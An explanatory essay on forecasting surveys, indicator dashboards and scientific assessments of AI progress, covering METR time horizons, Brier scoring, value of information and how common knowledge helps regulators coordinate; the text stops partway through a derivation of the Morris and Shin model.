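# Forecasting Exercises for Shared Awareness of AI Progress

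## What forecasting surveys, indicator dashboards and scientific assessments are

Forecasting surveys, indicator dashboards and scientific assessments help people track a development that is too large or too fast for any one person to follow. In a forecasting survey, people record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. For an indicator dashboard, an organisation repeats the same measurement over time and publishes each result. In a scientific assessment, an appointed group of experts judges what the existing evidence supports. Economists and climate scientists have relied on such exercises for decades, and several organisations now run them for artificial intelligence (AI).

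*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80% success rate. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When the survey opened, the record was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for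 the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

### The kinds of exercise

The simplest exercise is the one-off expert survey, in which someone sends a list of questions to people who know the field and publishes the answers. The format suits questions that nobody has put to forecasters before. For example, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, asked what would follow if AI agents took over AI research. Some economic models predict that many years of progress would then happen in months. But a single survey records opinion at only one point in time. If another team surveys another group a year later and gets a higher number, nobody can tell whether experts changed their minds or whether different experts replied.

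A repeated panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. The spring 2026 survey was the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and 264 of its experts and superforecasters had also answered the first wave in the summer of 2025. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose between the two waves, and this rise had to come from people revising their answers. However, panels lose members over time, and the remaining members may differ from those who left.

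Anyone may enter an open forecasting contest, and the organisers rank the entrants once the outcomes are known. The website AI Digest ran one on AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, later analysed the results. The 421 entrants forecast scores on five AI tests, the danger levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models, the revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. AI Digest found most of the entrants through its newsletter and its posts on X, so their median forecast represents its readers. Their broader views on AI also reflect this recruitment, as half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

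A scenario is a story about the future with dates attached, and grading one means later comparing those dates with what happened. The usual example is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, in which automated AI research causes a surge in AI capabilities. Two writers graded it within two weeks of each other in November 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, and concluded that actual progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, started from figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies, and found that the scenario's task lengths were more than a hundred times too long. The two writers reached different results because they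 compared different quantities, and a scenario, unlike a survey question, has no rule for which quantity to use.

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly by the same method, and an indicator dashboard is a page that collects the measurements. It need not contain any forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carried the Mythos result, is an example. It has a log of dated additions and corrections, so readers can see what METR knew and when. Testing a model takes METR at least a week or two, and the page has gaps. When METR posted the Mythos figure, the page still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR tells readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

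In a scientific assessment, experts review existing measurements, debate them, and report what conclusions they support and how strongly. They mostly don't collect new data or conduct surveys. The main example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the most comprehensive synthesis of the science of AI capabilities and risks. Fox adds that METR's chart is one of the report's key references, so the assessment relies partly on a dashboard, and any error in the chart can carry over into the assessment.

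### How people record and check a forecast

A single number is the easiest forecast to collect but the least informative, because it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the length of the longest task that a model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the result was equally likely to fall above or below that. She gave a one in five chance to a result under about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and the same chance to a result over about 40 hours (her 80th percentile). She started with the record at the time, about five hours, and extended the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours by December. She then raised her estimate because recent progress may have been faster than the trend. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities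 (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

A density forecast goes further and spreads probability over all the possible outcomes. One example is Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market in which people bet play money on the year's highest score on an index of AI ability. At one point the bets implied a probability of about 9% for a score below 165, 18% for 165 to 170, 28% for 170 to 175, 26% for 175 to 180, 11% for 180 to 185 and 8% for anything higher. Added up from the lowest scores, these probabilities reach 50% at about 174, which is the median of the distribution.

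The word "median" therefore has two easily confused uses. Cotra's 24 hours is the middle of one person's range, while LEAP's 3.4 hours is the middle of many people's answers. The width of one forecaster's range measures that person's uncertainty, and the spread between different people's central forecasts measures their disagreement. The members of a panel can agree closely on a number even if each of them considers it a rough guess.

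Resolution means deciding what happened so that a forecast can be checked, and a good question states the rule for it in advance. Manifold's market resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch changes its method, the latest official scores count, and the person resolving the question may adjust them to keep them comparable. Some outcomes have no such official figure. When LEAP asked when artificial general intelligence would exist, it let its panel decide the outcome, based on whether more than half of the panelists agree that a system meeting a written definition exists. Rules can also fail. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion during 2025, but the question was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April.

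The standard score for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

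Squaring the error is meant to reward honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so reporting anything higher or lower than q makes the expected score worse.

In AI Digest's contest, for example, the median entrant gave 60% to a rise in OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity, 65% to a rise for model autonomy, and 30% to a rise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are weak evidence of anyone's skill, but they show how much one confident miss can worsen an average score.

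The Brier score does not fit forecasts of quantities, such as hours or dollars. For these, one can report the surprise, which is the difference between the outcome and the recorded expectation, on a stated scale. For example, the median entrant expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The surprise was $14.4 billion on an absolute scale, or a factor of 1.9 on a ratio scale.

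### What the exercises measure

Most forecasts about AI concern scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real Python software problems, and the score is the percentage that a model solves. FrontierMath is scored the same way but consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, so a model that outperforms the experts scores above 1. According to Epoch AI, the best results at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 40.7% on FrontierMath and 1.13 on RE-Bench. The best FrontierMath score had been 2% a year earlier, just before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. When scores rise this quickly, a benchmark soon becomes less useful, because once models solve nearly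 all the problems, their scores are too close together to show which model is better.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, an attempt at a scale that AI models would take longer to max out. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes a typical time for each task from the successful attempts. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

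The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap is wider when the curve is shallower. If the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where H is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness, then the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b), or a quarter of H when b = 1. The choice of curve also changes both horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives can double the 80% horizon for recent models.

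A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who has known the code for years.

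In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses new and harder tasks. It estimates that the 50% horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Mythos's 80% horizon in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, the figure that overtook the LEAP survey. Extrapolating from that figure at the same doubling rate would put the 80% horizon at ten or eleven hours now.

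The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, so that Epoch AI can compare models from years apart even when no single benchmark is still useful for both. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score for a model at each level of the index. The index has no unit, such as hours or percent, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon after. A record score does not mean that a model can do an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and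 four others on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its staff.

### The question of use

The LEAP question about the 80% horizon specified a date, a measure and a success rate, but it was not tied to a decision that the answer would settle, such as whether to pass a bill or sign a budget. The same is true of much of what AI Digest's entrants forecast and of every data point on METR's chart. People still put a good deal of work into producing these numbers, and others read them closely. What is such an exercise good for when no particular decision depends on it?

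## Informing a decision and informing a public

Forecasts can provide decision support or build shared awareness. Decision support is information produced to help an identified person or body choose between identified options. Shared awareness means that the members of a group hold similar, well-founded beliefs about a matter and know roughly what the others believe. A survey question tied to no decision, like LEAP's on time horizons, may still help build shared awareness, but people disagree about whether that is worth pursuing.

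### What a forecast is worth to one decision-maker

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by seeing the information before choosing. Suppose an official must decide whether to prepare her agency for fast AI progress. Preparing costs 20. If progress is fast and the agency is unprepared, it loses 100. If she thinks the chance of fast progress is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100p, so preparing is better whenever p is above 20%.

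She starts at 30% and plans to prepare, which costs her 20. A survey of experts then moves her to 50%, and she still prepares at the same cost. The survey has changed her beliefs a good deal, but its value to her decision is zero.

That is the value of one result, judged afterwards. To value the survey in advance, she has to average over every result it might produce. Suppose it was equally likely to leave her at 50% or at 10%. At 50% she would prepare, at a cost of 20. At 10% she would skip the preparations and accept an expected loss of 10. Her expected cost is therefore 15 with the survey and 20 without it, so the survey was worth 5 before she saw it, even though the result she got changed nothing. It would have been worth nothing in advance if no possible result could have taken her below 20%. With a perfect forecast, she would pay 20 only in the 30% of cases where progress is fast, an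 average of 6, so no forecast can be worth more than 14 to her.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the general formula. If the possible results are e₁, e₂ and so on, and U(a) is the payoff of an action a, then

value = Σₖ Pr(eₖ) · maxₐ E[U(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

The first term is the expected value of choosing the best action after seeing the result, and the second is the expected value of choosing the best action without seeing it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that the first minus the second is never negative if the information is free, and that it is positive if the information might change the choice. The proof assumes that getting the information doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates the exception with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A published forecast of AI progress could also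 break this assumption, because AI companies can read it and change their plans.

The official's choice fits the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, names two limits of the model. It needs every consequence expressed as a number, and it assumes a user who cares only about average expense over the long run. The second assumption suits a road authority that decides on many winter nights whether to grit the roads, but is less suited to a government if it expects to face the arrival of very capable AI only once.

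### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

In his 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgement. Quality is how closely it matches what happens. Value is how much it benefits the people who use it to make decisions.

A forecast's quality can improve without its value increasing. If progress does turn out to be fast, the move from 30% to 50% improves the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25, but the official gains nothing. Murphy warned that a forecast of higher quality may even have lower value. Suppose the official faces her choice twice, and progress is fast the first time and slow the second. One forecaster gives fast progress 19% and then 0%, for an average Brier score of 0.33. Another gives it 21% and then 60%, for a worse score of 0.49. The official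 never prepares and loses 100 if she follows the more accurate forecaster, but she prepares both times and pays 40 if she follows the less accurate one.

Shared awareness is a state of a group, so it doesn't match any of Murphy's three kinds of forecast goodness. Consistency and quality describe the forecast, and value describes what a user gets from it. An adviser who privately gives a minister an honest, accurate and timely probability does well on all three, but no one else learns anything from the forecast.

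Awareness depends on the quality of forecasts, because beliefs based on bad forecasts are not well founded. It also depends on consistency between what experts believe and what they report, because readers cannot learn what experts believe from shaded answers. Experts may be tempted to shade their answers when the stakes are high. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider policymakers who ignore any risk, even to a billion lives, unless its probability is above about 1%. They recognize that a forecaster might want to round up, but advise forecasters to report what they believe and try to educate the policymakers instead.

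### The case for awareness

The argument for making awareness the aim is roughly that nobody yet knows who will need forecasts of AI progress or what they will be choosing between, and that some of the choices will work only if many people make them together. If people record their expectations now, everyone can learn later whose judgement to trust. A question written for one client also goes out of date when the client's problem changes.

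Not knowing the users turns out to matter less than one might think. Suppose each reader faces the official's kind of choice, but with a different ratio of cost to loss, and the ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1. Measure expense in units of the loss. A reader whose ratio is a prepares and pays a if the forecast p is above a. Otherwise the reader pays o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average expense over all readers is

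p²/2 + o(1 − p) = (p − o)²/2 + o/2.

Readers with a perfect forecast would still pay o/2 on average, because they would have to prepare when the event was coming. The avoidable part of the average cost is (p − o)²/2, or half the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, credit Murphy with this link between accuracy and average value, which he published in 1966. Because of this link, an accurate public forecast can be useful for decisions even if the forecasters don't know who its readers are.

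However, the result depends on the assumption that readers' ratios are spread evenly. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) shows that the right way to score a belief depends on the decisions a person expects to face. If most decisions about AI concern cheap precautions against rare disasters, the ratios cluster near zero, where forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

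When forecasters don't know who will read their work, they also have a reason to publish probabilities instead of a single best guess. Palmer and Richardson compared the two for heavy rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. The probability forecasts were worth more at every ratio of cost to loss, and the single forecast was worth nothing to users whose ratios were very high or very low.

The claim that the users are unknown is only partly true for AI. Companies that must choose safeguards for their next model are identifiable users with identifiable options. The claim fits governments better. A former UK Treasury policy adviser, who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) justify their survey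 of 296 machine-learning researchers in similarly open terms, saying it could improve policy and help governments develop rules for AI.

The need to act together is a stronger reason, because it can give value to a forecast that had none. Suppose the official's preparations protect her agency only if a second agency prepares too, and she puts the chance of that at q. Preparing is then worthwhile only if 100 × p × q is more than 20. At her original p of 30%, q must be above 67%. At 50%, it need only be above 40%. If she thinks q is between those two figures, the survey that was worthless to her when she acted alone now changes her decision. A private briefing would raise her p but give her little information about q. If each agency knows that the other has seen the same forecast, the forecast can raise both p and q.

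This applies only to choices that depend on other people's. A hospital considering buying an AI system to read scans needs to know how good the system will be, and other hospitals' expectations matter much less. Publishing a forecast also doesn't guarantee that people will read it. The founder of FutureSearch argues in *The near term potential of AI forecasting* that public forecasts can reach people who would never look for evidence against their own plans, but treats the impact of today's prediction markets as negligible compared with what such forecasts could achieve.

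One reason for both sides of a disagreement to record their expectations is that outcomes might settle what argument cannot. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's mind.

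METR's pilot study on automated AI research shows which outcomes could narrow disagreement between forecasters. Its eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while its ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups gave 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the gap. They also disagreed about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, where the experts' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. That gap did not close even when they were asked to suppose a tenfold acceleration. With so few participants, these figures are only suggestive, but they indicate that a record of expectations about AI capabilities may do little to settle arguments about AI's effects on society.

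A record of forecasts also needs enough participants. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed researchers who had answered a 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out random variation.

Tailored questions go out of date, but so do general ones, so this is a weak argument against tailoring. Forecasters in a tournament run by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues expected most existing AI benchmarks to max out within a few years, though none had been designed for a single client. Regularly asking new short-run questions is a better protection. Millner and Heyen (2017) study whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when people can adjust their decisions as they learn more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, citing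 a later version of this work, report that they can do so with acceptable drawbacks in a wide range of simulated conditions. This supports repeated surveys, but only on the basis of their benefits to decision-makers.

### The case against

Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions. Wilks justifies weather forecasting in the same way, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, describes its aim as better decisions. On this view, awareness that never changes what anyone does is worthless, and if it does change something, its defenders should be able to say what. Levinstein strengthens this objection by showing that practical value alone can explain why a person should want accurate beliefs before knowing how they will be used, so there seems to be no need to treat awareness as a separate kind of value.

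Critics also suspect that people cite "awareness" as a benefit when they have no results to show. A forecaster who ranked first on Manifold for about a year makes this case in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. The movement's results elsewhere include hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities, but the essay finds no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. It compares forecasting to blockchain, another tool whose enthusiasts look for problems to apply it to, and adds that forecasting is easy to mistake for useful work because it is fun.

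Experts could spend the same time forecasting the effects of policies. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy on questions that may have little to do with any action. They want forecasters to estimate how likely a disaster is if a government adopts a policy immediately, and how likely it is if the government does not. Policymakers can then rank policies by dividing the difference between the two estimates by each policy's cost.

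They propose an evidence ratio for choosing what else to ask. The ratio is the gap between forecasters' average estimates of a later event if the answer to a question is yes and if it is no, divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. In their illustration, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI scores over 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. The chance is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, so the baseball question isn't worth asking experts.

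McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a related method. They interviewed experts to find questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then had superforecasters, though only eight, judge how informative the answers would be. The average new question about events up to 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. But the researchers counted a question as valuable if its answer would shift beliefs about extinction, whether or not anyone would then act differently. By that standard the official's survey was valuable, because it moved her from 30% to 50%. Better questions of this kind would improve awareness at least as directly as they would improve decisions.

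Tailoring forecasts to officials doesn't ensure that they use them. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a British minister's office is likely to send back advice containing a percentage as too technical, and officials laugh when asked whether they read large forecasting reports. The author has sold forecasting workshops to government, and so has an interest in concluding that such work should get more money. Still, the account is a problem for both aims, since a report that nobody opens can't inform a decision or a public. In the author's experience, forecasting helps most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Each learns what the other believes, which is part of shared awareness, while they are making a decision.

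### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, answered the funding critique in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He compares the institute's work to public measurement projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits reach many people and are hard to trace. In one of his examples, which is publicly documented, the tournament's findings about benchmarks helped prompt the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. Those findings included that progress on benchmarks had little bearing on disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg has an obvious stake in the argument, but he concedes that the impact of forecasting research so far is far from what he had hoped, and that conditional forecasts about policies are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers.

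Even if forecasts are valuable only through the decisions they affect, organisers need not name those decisions in advance. The calculation with unknown readers shows how a forecast can be useful to people its makers never meet, and the example of the two agencies shows how it can be more useful when others see it too. The complaint about excuses is stronger. An organiser who aims at awareness should have to say whose beliefs the exercise ought to change, and then check whether they changed.

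Conditional questions about policies have a weakness, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge, because nobody can observe what a policy would have done if a government had adopted it immediately. They use reciprocal scoring instead, in which two teams of skilled forecasters try to predict each other's median answer. The teams get their scores within days, but they may agree because they share the same mistake. The method also measures how well people know what others believe. To decide how far to trust such answers, one needs to know how the same people did on questions whose answers are now known. Rosenberg reports that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. He can know this only because someone asked them plain questions with set dates, which weren't written for a particular client.

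So the two kinds of question depend on each other, and people disagree about how to divide the experts' time and the donors' money between them. There is little evidence to settle this. In the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said she knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. An organiser of a 2026 forecasting survey, also commenting on the critique, called the survey's impact unclear and the decision to run it borderline. Setting it up had taken 18 hours of the organiser's time and perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's. A survey that takes so little time does not need to achieve much to be worthwhile, but the critique is far more serious for platforms and research programmes that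 cost millions of dollars a year.

### Three mixed cases

Many forecasts inform both a decision and a public. One way to separate these purposes is to ask what people would lose if only one person received the forecast. If only a regional governor received a hurricane warning, she could still order an evacuation, but residents could no longer decide for themselves when to board up their windows or leave. Most of what they would lose is support for decisions that each household can make separately. A simple warning serves some households better than others because its issuer has chosen one threshold for everyone. A warning issued at a 20% chance suits people whose precautions cost a fifth of what they stand to lose, but comes too early for people whose precautions cost two fifths. Wilks favours probabilities because they let users choose their own thresholds.

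An inflation forecast can support a central bank's decisions on interest rates even if the bank keeps it secret. Publishing the forecast also creates shared awareness, because employers and unions can then go into wage talks with a figure that each side knows the other has seen.

A classified estimate is decision support for a small group of officials. It can also create shared awareness, which doesn't have to be public, if the officials read and discuss it together. But outsiders can't check it or learn from its errors. In defending his institute, Rosenberg writes that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, but he can't share most of the details, so readers can't judge how much the forecasts mattered. Secrecy can also limit shared awareness among the officials themselves. If each of them reads the estimate alone, they may all come to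 believe it without knowing whether the others have read it.

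## When everyone knows that everyone knows

Officials who each read a classified estimate alone have only private beliefs, even if those beliefs are the same. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if every member also knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student has heard this, but each may think she is the only one. When one student mentions it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows.

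### From private belief to common knowledge

The extra layers matter when people want to act together. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink, and each colleague wants to get off only if the other does. One sees the other look up and search the crowd for him, so he knows that she heard the shout. But he can't tell whether she has spotted him, so he doesn't know whether she knows that he heard it too, and he stays on the bus.

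The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. He answered the common objection that real people don't reason through endless layers by showing that they don't have to. In his account, everyone has reason to believe that some public event happened, and the event gives everyone reason to believe that the others noticed it. People must also draw the same conclusion from the event and know that they share the background and habits of reasoning that lead to it. They could then work out every further layer if they needed to.

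Common knowledge of a result doesn't create common knowledge about AI progress unless people draw the same conclusion from it. Two regulators may both see METR post a time horizon of three hours, and each may know that the other saw it. If one takes the figure as a sign of fast progress and the other as a curiosity about software tasks, they still lack common knowledge of how fast AI is progressing. A forecast published beforehand helps, because both can then see whether the result came in above or below it.

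Chwe's evidence that publicity has a value of its own comes partly from advertising. Some products, such as films, appeal more to people when others want them too. Chwe found that advertising on popular American television programmes cost more per viewer, and that companies selling such products were willing to pay the premium. Viewers of a popular programme know that many other people are watching the same advertisement.

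A survey can make people's beliefs common knowledge without bringing them into agreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, because each person's probability is evidence about what that person has seen. Yet the specialists and superforecasters who debated threats to humanity still disagreed after learning each other's estimates. If the theorem applies to them, they either started from different assumptions or did not accept that each other's estimates came from sound reasoning.

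### Two regulators who both wait

Suppose two regulators in neighbouring countries are each deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI by making companies test their models before release. The rules work if both countries adopt them, but if only one does, companies move to the other. If AI is moving fast, preparing pays a regulator 2 if the other prepares too and −3 if she prepares alone. Waiting pays 0. If q is the probability that the other will prepare, preparing pays on average

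2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

which is above zero only if q is above 60%.

Private evidence has convinced each regulator that AI is moving fast. But each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other is convinced too, and knows that an unconvinced regulator would wait. So q is at most 50%, and both wait. Each gets 0 when she could have had 2, although both are right about AI and neither has reasoned badly.

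A private tip isn't enough to make either regulator act. Suppose the first regulator hears from a mutual contact that the second is convinced, and the second doesn't know about the conversation. The second still thinks there is only an even chance that the first is convinced, so she waits. The first can work this out, so she waits too.

If two regulators read a public report of fast AI progress, and each can see that the other has read it, both can reasonably prepare. They may still wait, because a regulator who expects the other to wait does best by waiting too, whatever they both know about AI. The report gives them an opportunity to act together, but they may also need a joint statement, or a history of acting on such reports, before they do.

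The regulators don't need full common knowledge, however. If each is 80% sure that the other has read the report, and 90% sure that a regulator who has read it will act, then q is 72% and both prepare. At 70% and 80%, q is 56% and both wait. A report that regulators discuss in the same room may therefore achieve more than a better one that reaches them by email. Similarly, Chwe argues that news travels more slowly through close-knit groups, but that such groups often coordinate better, because people whose friends know each other are more likely to know what their friends know.

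The report could do all this without telling either regulator anything new about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old puzzle that shows how. Some guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Suppose two guests are messy. Both already know that the announcement is true, because each can see the other's face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then realises that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, known that hers was the messy one, and wiped it at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that her own face was messy.

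### Misjudging what others believe

People can also be confidently wrong about each other, rather than just unsure as the regulators were. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold an opinion but believe that most of the others hold the opposite one. It can arise when people keep quiet because they expect disapproval, and everyone then takes the silence for disagreement.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers paid them for accurate guesses of how many others in their session agreed, about three quarters guessed too low, although the average man knew half of the others.

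The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number and offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. Learning only what their neighbours thought was enough to change some men's choices. Among the informed men, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had had an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

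Corrections of this kind often achieve less. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many fellow citizens accept that climate change is human-caused, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure did almost nothing, apart from possibly making them slightly more willing to express their opinion. Correcting beliefs about others should change behaviour only when those beliefs were holding people back. The two results may differ because a Saudi husband could expect his neighbours to judge the step he was considering, while most people can change how they live without asking what their compatriots think about the climate.

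Part of the measured gap may also come from how people estimate shares rather than from silence. Geiger and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate large shares of any kind and overestimate small ones. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that two thirds of Americans worry about climate change, while the average guess was 43%. The guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, possibly because many people defaulted to a familiar fraction.

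Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 people who work on making AI systems behave as intended. These researchers did not think that work on making AI safer and work on making it more capable exclude each other, but they predicted that their community would think so. A survey must ask people both what they think and what they expect others to answer to find such a gap in beliefs about the speed of AI.

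### The weight of a public figure

Good's proof that free information can't make a decision worse on average applies to one person choosing alone. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the guarantee can fail in a group whose members want their actions to match both the truth and each other's actions.

Let θ be the true time in which some measure of AI ability doubles, and let a be the doubling time that a particular regulator plans for. There are many regulators, and each one's loss is

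(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(L − L̄).

Here L is the average squared distance between her plan and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L over the whole group. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards agreement. Since L − L̄ averages zero across the group, others' losses offset whatever one regulator gains by agreeing with them, and the group as a whole benefits only from being close to the truth.

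The plan that minimises her expected loss is

a = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average plan).

She has two pieces of evidence, a public signal y that everyone sees and a private signal x that only she sees. Each equals θ plus an independent random error. The public signal has precision α and the private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Her best estimate of θ is (αy + βx)/(α + β), so if she cared only about accuracy, she would put a weight of α/(α + β) on the public signal.

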